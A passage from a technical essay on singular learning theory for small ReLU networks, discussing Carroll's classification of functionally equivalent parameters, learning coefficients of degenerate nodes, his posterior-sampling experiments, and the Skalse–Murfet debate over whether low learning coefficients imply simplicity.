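f(x) = ReLU(x₁ − 1) + ReLU(x₂ − 1) + ReLU(−x₁ − 1) + ReLU(−x₂ − 1)

Carroll uses this network to illustrate folds and does not classify its equivalent parameters, but his theorem makes the classification straightforward. The outgoing weights are all 1, so a set of nodes can reverse together if their incoming weight vectors sum to zero.

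| Nodes reversed | New constant c |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| The two with boundaries x₁ = ±1 | −2 |
| The two with boundaries x₂ = ±1 | −2 |
| All four | −4 |

There are 24 permutations and 4 allowed reversals, so W₀ has 96 separate pieces. The four scaling factors can vary freely within each piece, so each piece is a four-dimensional surface in the 17-dimensional parameter space. The other 13 directions change the function, which matches 3d + 1 = 13.

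The number of pieces depends on which groups of nodes cancel exactly. If we change the third node's outgoing weight from 1 to 1.1, the x₁ pair no longer cancels, and neither does the group of all four nodes. Only the x₂ pair can still reverse, which leaves 48 pieces. Each piece is still four-dimensional, because scaling and permutation do not depend on the values of the weights.

### When the model has spare nodes

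If the model has more nodes than the truth (m < d), each of the truth's m lines must still be the boundary of at least one node. Carroll concludes that every excess node either is degenerate or shares a boundary with one of these m nodes, and that the changes of slope along each shared line must add up to the truth's change of slope there. For example, two copies of ReLU(x₂ − 1/3) sum to 2 ReLU(x₂ − 1/3).

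This list is complete for one excess node but not for two or more. A pair of excess nodes can lie on a line where the truth has no fold if they cancel, as in ReLU(z) − ReLU(z) = 0. Carroll overlooks such pairs in his sketch because he assumes that every non-degenerate node produces a visible fold. These pairs don't lower the learning coefficient, because each constrains three directions in parameter space, while setting both outgoing weights to zero constrains only two.

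The corresponding classification for tanh does include cancelling groups. *Functional Equivalence and Path Connectivity of Reducible Hyperbolic Tangent Networks* (Farrugia-Roberts, 2023) gives an algorithm that brings any network with one hidden layer into a standard form. It removes or merges the units that meet Fukumizu's three conditions, then fixes the signs of the remaining units and sorts them. Tracing every way a parameter could have reached the standard form gives the full set of equivalent parameters. In a ReLU network, one cannot merge two units with exactly opposite weights and biases, because ReLU(−z) is not −ReLU(z).

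Spare nodes also join pieces of the set that would otherwise be separate. Farrugia-Roberts proves that if a tanh network has at least one redundant unit, a path of straight segments within the set connects any two equivalent parameters. The path needs at most seven segments if half of the units could compute the function. The main step is to give a blank unit the incoming weights of a working one, transfer the outgoing weight to it, and then blank the original. This also works for ReLU nodes, so one spare node connects the permuted copies of a ReLU network.

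Reversed copies can need more. Consider again the truth ReLU(x − 1) + ReLU(−x − 1) + 2, now with four nodes in the model. For s between 0 and 1, the function

(1 − s) ReLU(x − 1) + s ReLU(1 − x) + (1 − s) ReLU(−x − 1) + s ReLU(x + 1) + 2 − 2s

always equals the truth, and increasing s from 0 to 1 reverses both nodes. With only three nodes there is no such path. One boundary would have a single node, which faces one way or the other, so it could not match a gradual reversal at the other boundary.

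### Do the ends of the segment hold more of the posterior?

Carroll shows how spare nodes affect the loss using the truth ReLU(x) and the model ReLU(w₁x) + ReLU(w₂x), which has no biases and has both outgoing weights fixed at 1. For positive x and non-negative weights, the model's slope is w₁ + w₂, which must equal 1 to match the truth. A negative weight would make the model output positive values for negative inputs, where the truth is zero. W₀ is therefore the segment w₁ + w₂ = 1 with w₁, w₂ ≥ 0. One node is degenerate at each end, (1, 0) and (0, 1), and both nodes contribute in between.

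With inputs uniform on [−√6, √6], Carroll finds

- K = (w₁ + w₂ − 1)² if both weights are at least 0,
- K = w₁² + (w₂ − 1)² if w₁ ≤ 0 and w₂ ≥ 0,
- K = (w₁ − 1)² + w₂² if w₁ ≥ 0 and w₂ ≤ 0, and
- K = (w₁ + w₂)² + 1 if both are at most 0.

(He again leaves out a constant factor, here ½.) He notes the valley is slightly wider at the ends and says this suggests more posterior density where a node is degenerate.

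The widening is real. At (0, 1), moving a distance t at right angles to the segment gives a loss of 2t² towards positive w₁ but only t² towards negative w₁. But it doesn't put more of the posterior there. The area with K < ε is 2√ε along the segment plus a half-disc of area πε/2 at each end, for a total of

V(ε) = 2√ε + πε for ε < 1

At ε = 0.0001, the two half-discs make up about 1.5% of the total, and this share goes to zero as ε does. A disc of radius 0.1 centred on an endpoint contains a low-loss area of about 0.0016, compared with 0.0028 for the same disc centred on the middle of the segment, because the segment runs through only half of the first disc. The learning coefficient is ½ at both places, so this example does not show the preference that Carroll expects.

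When the outgoing weights and biases are fixed, a degenerate node gains no extra freedom. In Carroll's full network with two inputs, a true network with m nodes contributes (3m + 1)/2 to λ, and one excess node adds an amount that depends on how it is made redundant. Carroll does not calculate these amounts, but they follow from the volume rule.

| Excess node | Free parameters, out of 4 | Added to λ |
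|---|---|---|
| Outgoing weight zero, boundary crossing the inputs | 3 | 1/2 |
| Shares a boundary and active side with another node, both outgoing weights non-zero | 2 | 2/3 |
| Incoming weights zero, bias positive, outgoing weight non-zero | 2 | 1 |

The value 2/3 comes from the corner of the ReLU. If two nodes share a boundary and we move their lines apart by a small δ while keeping the total change in slope the same, the function changes only in a strip of width about δ. The error there is also about δ, so the loss is of order δ³ instead of δ². The lines can separate in two ways, by shifting and by tilting, so the low-loss region has area proportional to ε^(2/3).

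Carroll's expectation therefore holds for a node with zero outgoing weight. Such a node's advantage over a shared boundary grows only as n^(1/6), which is a factor of about 4.6 at n = 10,000, ignoring constants. But a node that is degenerate because its incoming weights are zero and its bias is positive does worse than a shared boundary.

### Inputs from a bounded region

The classification assumes that inputs can occur anywhere in the plane. Carroll warns that there may be additional true parameters if inputs come from a bounded region, because the model then has to match the true function only there. He gives the example of a true function that is zero everywhere and the one-node model q ReLU(wx + b) on the interval (−a, a). If the node is active only outside the interval, the model's output on the interval is zero for every value of q. He calls the bounded case "an entirely different can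 of worms" and does not pursue it.

In this example the extra parameters fill a region of full dimension, because the node is inactive on the whole interval whenever b ≤ −a|w|. For a = 1 and a uniform prior on w and b between −1 and 1, this region is a quarter of the prior volume, and the loss is exactly zero throughout it. V(ε) therefore never falls below a quarter, so λ = 0. In the larger networks, an excess node that is inactive on all inputs also adds nothing to λ, which is less than any of the configurations in the table adds.

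However, Carroll's proof still works on any connected open region that every boundary of the truth crosses, provided the model has no spare nodes. Each node must still produce one of the folds in that region, and an affine function that is zero on an open region is zero everywhere.

In deeper networks, inputs can be restricted even when the data are unbounded, because a second hidden layer receives only the non-negative outputs of the first. Petzka and colleagues point out that a node in that layer with only positive incoming weights and no negative bias is always active, so it acts as a linear function. One can mix two such nodes with a suitable matrix and undo the mixing in the next layer, leaving the network's function unchanged. This does not require exact cancellation, so it remains possible after small changes to the weights. Petzka and colleagues considered all-positive incoming weights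 unlikely in practice, because about half of each neuron's incoming weights were negative in a simple network they trained on images of handwritten digits. They noted, however, that a node can be always active for other reasons. *Complete Identification of Deep ReLU Networks through Łukasiewicz Logic* (2026) proves that some symmetries of ReLU networks span at least three layers and cannot be reduced to changes within single layers. Applying Carroll's list to each layer of a deep ReLU network would therefore miss some equivalent parameters.

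## Judging whether the degeneracy affects what is learned

Apart from scaling and permutation, the symmetries that Carroll classifies need an exact coincidence: weights that cancel, a shared boundary, or a weight of exactly zero. Each of these coincidences has probability zero if a network's parameters are drawn from a density, so it is fair to ask why they should matter. Carroll raises this objection himself, citing *Functional vs. Parametric Equivalence of ReLU Networks* (2020), in which, by his account, Phuong and Lampert prove that almost all ReLU networks whose layers never widen have only scaling and permutation symmetries.

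### Does probability zero matter?

For each architecture of this kind, Phuong and Lampert construct one network such that every "general" network computing the same function is a rescaled and permuted copy of it. Almost all networks are general, but this does not imply that almost all functions determine their networks up to rescaling and permutation. With two inputs and one hidden layer, the theorem covers only networks with exactly two hidden nodes. For deeper networks, that stronger claim is false, since *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* (2019) describes a positive-measure set of networks with additional symmetries. According to *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks* (2026), there is still no general description of equivalent parameters beyond one hidden layer.

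The objection is still correct for Carroll's networks with inputs from the whole plane. The theorem of Petzka and colleagues covers any number of hidden nodes, and its conditions fail only with probability zero. But Carroll's experiments draw inputs from the square [−1, 1]², where a node is inactive on every input whenever b ≤ −(|w₁| + |w₂|). Under his standard normal prior, a node meets this condition with a probability of about 11%, calculated from the solid angle of a cone. About a fifth of two-node networks drawn from the prior therefore have at least one node whose parameters can all change without affecting the function.

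Carroll replies that a parameter close to a singular one computes almost the same function. A network found by training may not be compressible, but it can be extremely close to one that is. Phuong and Lampert had similarly suggested that exact equivalence classes might be small while far more parameters compute a function within ε of the original.

I think the reply is right but incomplete. Having probability zero doesn't settle the matter, because the true parameter of a regular model is a single point, which also has probability zero, and the posterior still concentrates around it. The relevant quantity is how much prior volume lies near the point at a given loss. The reply therefore also depends on the region near the singular parameters having a smaller learning coefficient than its competitors and a loss low enough for the amount of data.

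Daniel Murfet's distinction helps with the first requirement. In the AXRP podcast interview *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*, he calls the scaling of ReLU nodes a "boring" generic symmetry. It is enough to show that a network is singular, but he would see little reason to care if it were the only degeneracy. He cares about the theory because different solutions can have different amounts of degeneracy. Carroll's proof that the Fisher matrix is degenerate at every parameter uses only scaling, so Murfet's distinction makes the proof somewhat less significant.

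Murfet's example is a loss function of ten variables with several local minima. Near one minimum the loss is a sum of ten squares, so the learning coefficient is 5. Near another, slightly higher minimum it is a sum of eight squares, so the coefficient is 4. By the free energy formula, the posterior puts more mass near the higher minimum as long as n times the extra loss is less than log n, ignoring bounded terms. At n = 10,000, the extra loss can be up to 0.0009.

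### Rotating two nodes until one is enough

Carroll tested for such a preference in the next post of his sequence. The model has two hidden nodes, and the truth is

f₀(x) = ReLU(x₁ cos θ + x₂ sin θ − 1/3) + ReLU(−x₁ cos θ + x₂ sin θ − 1/3)

As θ increases from 0 to π/2, the two weight vectors rotate towards each other. At π/2 they coincide, and the true function is 2 ReLU(x₂ − 1/3), which needs only one node. Carroll sampled the posterior with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which proposes new parameters by simulating a particle moving over the loss surface. He ran four trials of 20,000 samples for each value of θ.

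To remove the scaling symmetry, Carroll multiplied each node's incoming weights by the size of its outgoing weight. He classified a sample as "non-degenerate" if both of the resulting effective weights had lengths close to 1, and as "degenerate" if one length was close to 0 and the other close to 2.

The posterior switched from the non-degenerate group to the degenerate one at about θ = 1.26, before the one-node network could reproduce the truth exactly. At θ = π/2, almost none of the samples were in the non-degenerate group, although it contains parameters that reproduce the truth exactly.

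Carroll cautions that the prior is centred at zero, so it may favour small weights and hence degenerate nodes. He found the same behaviour with flatter priors, but the chains could become very unstable and return high-loss samples, and he did not pursue this. He also says that fixed boundaries are an imperfect way to sort the samples, and that more samples fall outside both groups at intermediate angles.

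The width of the bands used to classify samples matters more than this suggests. At π/2, two nodes with effective weights of length 0.5 and 1.5 on the same activation boundary also reproduce the truth, but if the bands are narrow, such a sample belongs to neither group. Non-degenerate samples are therefore nearly absent partly because the definition accepts only an even split. At θ = 1.26, the best one-node network has an effective weight of about 1.66, by a least-squares calculation that Carroll does not make, so it counts as degenerate only if the band around 2 extends at least 0.34 on each side. The switch is probably real, but I wouldn't rely much on the exact angle.

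### What the theory predicts at π/2

Because the loss of a ReLU network isn't analytic, Watanabe's free energy formula doesn't strictly apply to this experiment, as Carroll acknowledges. He relies instead on a bound from Nagayasu and Watanabe (2023), in *Bayesian Free Energy of Deep ReLU Neural Network in Overparametrized Cases*. When a ReLU network can represent the truth, they prove that the average free energy satisfies

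E[Fₙ] ≤ nS + λ_ReLU log n + C

where S is the entropy of the truth and C is a constant. For bounded inputs, λ_ReLU is half the number of parameters in the true network, however many extra nodes or layers the model has.

The argument avoids power series. Jensen's inequality gives

E[Fₙ] ≤ nS − log ∫ exp(−nK(w)) φ(w) dw

Restricting the integral to part of the parameter space can only increase the right-hand side, so we can choose a convenient region. Nagayasu and Watanabe use parameters at which the spare nodes output zero and the rest of the network is close to the truth. Applying a ReLU never increases the distance between two inputs, so small errors in the weights produce proportionally small errors in the output. If the necessary parameters stay within about 1/√n of their true values, nK stays bounded, and each of these parameters contributes ½ log n.

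At π/2 the true network has one node and a constant, which makes five parameters, so the bound is 2.5 log n, the value Carroll uses. The version of the bound for unbounded inputs adds a term for the spare node and gives 3 log n. Both are well below the BIC's 4.5 log n for the nine-parameter model, so the BIC does penalize this model too much.

However, to tell which configuration the posterior prefers, one needs the volume of low-loss parameters near each configuration, which an upper bound on the total free energy does not give. Neither Carroll nor Nagayasu and Watanabe calculate these volumes, but the earlier counts for excess nodes give them. The working node and the constant contribute 2 to the learning coefficient. The spare node adds nothing if it is inactive on the whole square, 1/2 if it is active there but has an outgoing weight of zero, and 2/3 if it shares the working node's boundary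 and active side. The totals are 2, 5/2 and 8/3.

No configuration has a coefficient below 2. This is because at least one node must produce the fold, whatever the spare node's parameters are, and the four directions that change the function at that node have a volume of at most order ε².

Adding 2 and 2/3 for a shared boundary assumes that the four quadratic directions do not interact with the separation δ of the two lines, in which the loss is cubic. In the low-loss region, the quadratic directions are of order ε^(1/2) and δ is of order ε^(1/3). The cross terms are of order ε^(1/2) × ε^(2/3) = ε^(7/6), which is negligible compared with ε.

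| Count at θ = π/2 | Penalty | At n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| BIC, nine parameters | 4.5 log n | 41.4 |
| Bound for bounded inputs, as Carroll uses it | 2.5 log n | 23.0 |
| Direct count, spare node inactive on the square | 2 log n | 18.4 |
| Direct count, spare node active, outgoing weight zero | 2.5 log n | 23.0 |
| Direct count, shared boundary | (8/3) log n | 24.6 |

The value 2.5 appears twice for unrelated reasons. In the bound, it counts the scaling direction of the working node, even though moving along that direction does not increase the loss. Using the volume ε² in Jensen's inequality removes this excess and gives the sharper bound 2 log n.

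The direct counts support Carroll's conclusion but change the explanation. A spare node with zero outgoing weight has an advantage of only n^(1/6) over a shared boundary, while a node that is inactive on the whole square has an advantage of n^(2/3), or about 460 at n = 10,000, ignoring constants. So the strong preference comes from the bounded input region, which Carroll set aside when he classified the true parameters. His sorting rule also misses some of these inactive nodes, because their effective weights need not be small.

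The same numbers show roughly how large the sample can be before the reply to the probability-zero objection fails. At θ = 1.26, representing the truth takes both nodes. The two-node network has a coefficient of 7/2, while a one-node network with an inactive spare has 2. The best one-node network has a loss of about 0.0008 at unit noise, and its advantage of 1.5 log n from the smaller coefficient outweighs n times this loss until n is about 18,000. Beyond that, the posterior should favour the two-node network at this angle, and the switch should move closer to π/2. The prior and other bounded terms could change this estimate of n considerably.

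The free energy is also related to prediction error. Nagayasu and Watanabe use the identity that the average generalization error equals the increase in average free energy from n to n + 1 data points, minus S. If the free energy has the expected expansion, a penalty of λ log n gives an error of about λ/n. At n = 10,000, this is 0.0002 for λ = 2 and 0.00045 for a regular model with nine parameters.

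### Two exact solutions with unequal shares

Carroll's other experiment compares two configurations that have no spare nodes. The true network has three nodes with biases of −1/3 and weight vectors of length 1, spaced evenly around a circle. All three are inactive in the centre of the square. Since the weight vectors sum to zero, reversing all three nodes and changing the constant from 0 to −1 leaves the function the same. The reversed nodes are all active in the centre, where their slopes cancel.

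The posterior disfavoured the cancelling configuration, even though it reproduced the true function exactly. Carroll then increased the length of one of the true weight vectors from 1 towards 3, which made the cancellation inexact. Once the length reached about 2, no samples remained near the cancelling configuration.

Reversing nodes leaves the learning coefficient at 5 here, so the preference should not keep growing with n, as Carroll also suspected. Part of the preference comes from the prior, whose density at c = −1 is 61% of its density at c = 0, while the other parameters differ only in sign. In a simpler example in his thesis, Carroll found that the preference depends strongly on the relative error in the central region, and that a larger input region reduces this error.

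The results of the four trials may also partly reflect where the sampling chains started. With no spare nodes, the two configurations lie on separate pieces of W₀, and a chain can move between them only by crossing parameters with higher loss. This experiment gives much weaker evidence that degeneracy affects learning than the experiment with rotating nodes does.

### Low learning coefficients and simple functions

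Even if the posterior favors parameters with low learning coefficients, that doesn't mean it favors simple functions, or functions that generalize well on real data. This is Joar Skalse's main objection in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* (November 2023). He argues that any bias toward simplicity must come from the prior and the parameter-function map, which assigns a function to each parameter, and that the theory explains little about either. His example is a model with 15 parameters that learns polynomials of degree 4. The model meets the theory's assumptions, but an intuitively implausible function can have a lower learning coefficient than a plausible one.

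An even smaller model shows the same thing. Let f(x,w) = (1 − w⁴) p(x), where p is any complicated polynomial. Near w = 0 the model computes p, and if p is the truth, K is proportional to w⁸, so λ = 1/8. Near w = 1 it computes the zero function, and if that is the truth, K is proportional to (w − 1)² to leading order, so λ = 1/2. The penalty is four times as large for the zero function as for p because whoever designed the map from w to functions chose to put p at the singularity.

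Murfet replied that the learning coefficient measures how hard it is to refine an almost true parameter within a particular model, and was never meant to measure complexity in this absolute sense. He separated the question of how overparameterized models can generalize at all from the question of why neural networks do so on natural data. He thinks the theory comes close to answering the first question, subject to conditions such as whether the limit of large n is relevant in practice. He agreed with Skalse that existing results are far from answering the second, and accepted that some expository posts had led readers to think otherwise.

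Carroll called the polynomial example "pathological" and expected a reasonable correlation between the learning coefficient and simplicity in practice. He pointed to his own experiment, in which the posterior concentrated on the one-node network. He added that a regular polynomial model can also set its high-order coefficients to zero, but its posterior doesn't concentrate there. Skalse agreed that low learning coefficients are almost certainly correlated with simplicity in neural networks, but argued that this correlation doesn't follow from the mathematics without further assumptions about the networks.

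I think Skalse is right. In Carroll's experiment, the degenerate configuration is simple because removing a node from a ReLU network leaves a function with fewer folds. This is a fact about the parameter-function map that singularity alone doesn't imply. In the same discussion, Patrick Foré of the University of Amsterdam suggested a compromise, which is to study the map as part of the theory of singular models and ask how it relates to the learning coefficient.

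### From the posterior to training

As Carroll says, people train neural networks by gradient descent, which does not sample from the posterior. The Bayesian theory has no notion of training time. The closest quantity is the number of data points, which is not equivalent. He calls this gap between gradient descent and the Bayesian theory one of the fundamental open questions in applying the theory to deep learning.

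The scaling symmetry gives a concrete example of the difference. *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks* notes that parameter symmetries can produce conservation laws during training. For Carroll's networks, the law follows from the identity that he uses to prove them singular. In the limit of very small steps, gradient descent moves each parameter at a rate equal to minus the derivative of the loss L. For each hidden node this gives

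d/dt (|wᵢ|² + bᵢ² − qᵢ²) = −2 (wᵢ·∂L/∂wᵢ + bᵢ ∂L/∂bᵢ − qᵢ ∂L/∂qᵢ) = 0

Training keeps the quantity on the left at its initial value, while the posterior spreads along the whole scaling valley according to the prior. This difference is harmless at the end of training because scaling leaves the function unchanged, but it shows that training and the posterior can cover the same valley very differently.

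Finite data are a problem even for an ideal Bayesian. *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* accepts that Watanabe's limit is correct for large enough n, but objects that the error at finite n may be enormous in high-dimensional networks, perhaps exponential in the number of parameters. The limit also requires an exact singularity. Real data rarely come from a network with an exactly redundant node, so in practice the relevant singularity is usually a near-singularity that lasts over some range of n, as at θ = 1.26.

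The evidence from larger networks is about stages of training. In the AXRP interview, Murfet describes transformers with about three million parameters, trained on text, whose training divides into four or five qualitatively different stages that are mostly invisible in the loss curve. The theory predicts jumps between kinds of solution as a Bayesian sees more data, and he regards the stages as a reason to take the prediction seriously for gradient descent. But he says that no theorem justifies carrying it over, and that its relevance to very large models remains unclear. *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (Lakkapragada, 2025) also tests the theory, but in toy settings. A network with three million parameters is a far better test than one with nine, but stages in training do not by themselves show that a lower learning coefficient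 caused the network to settle on one solution over another.
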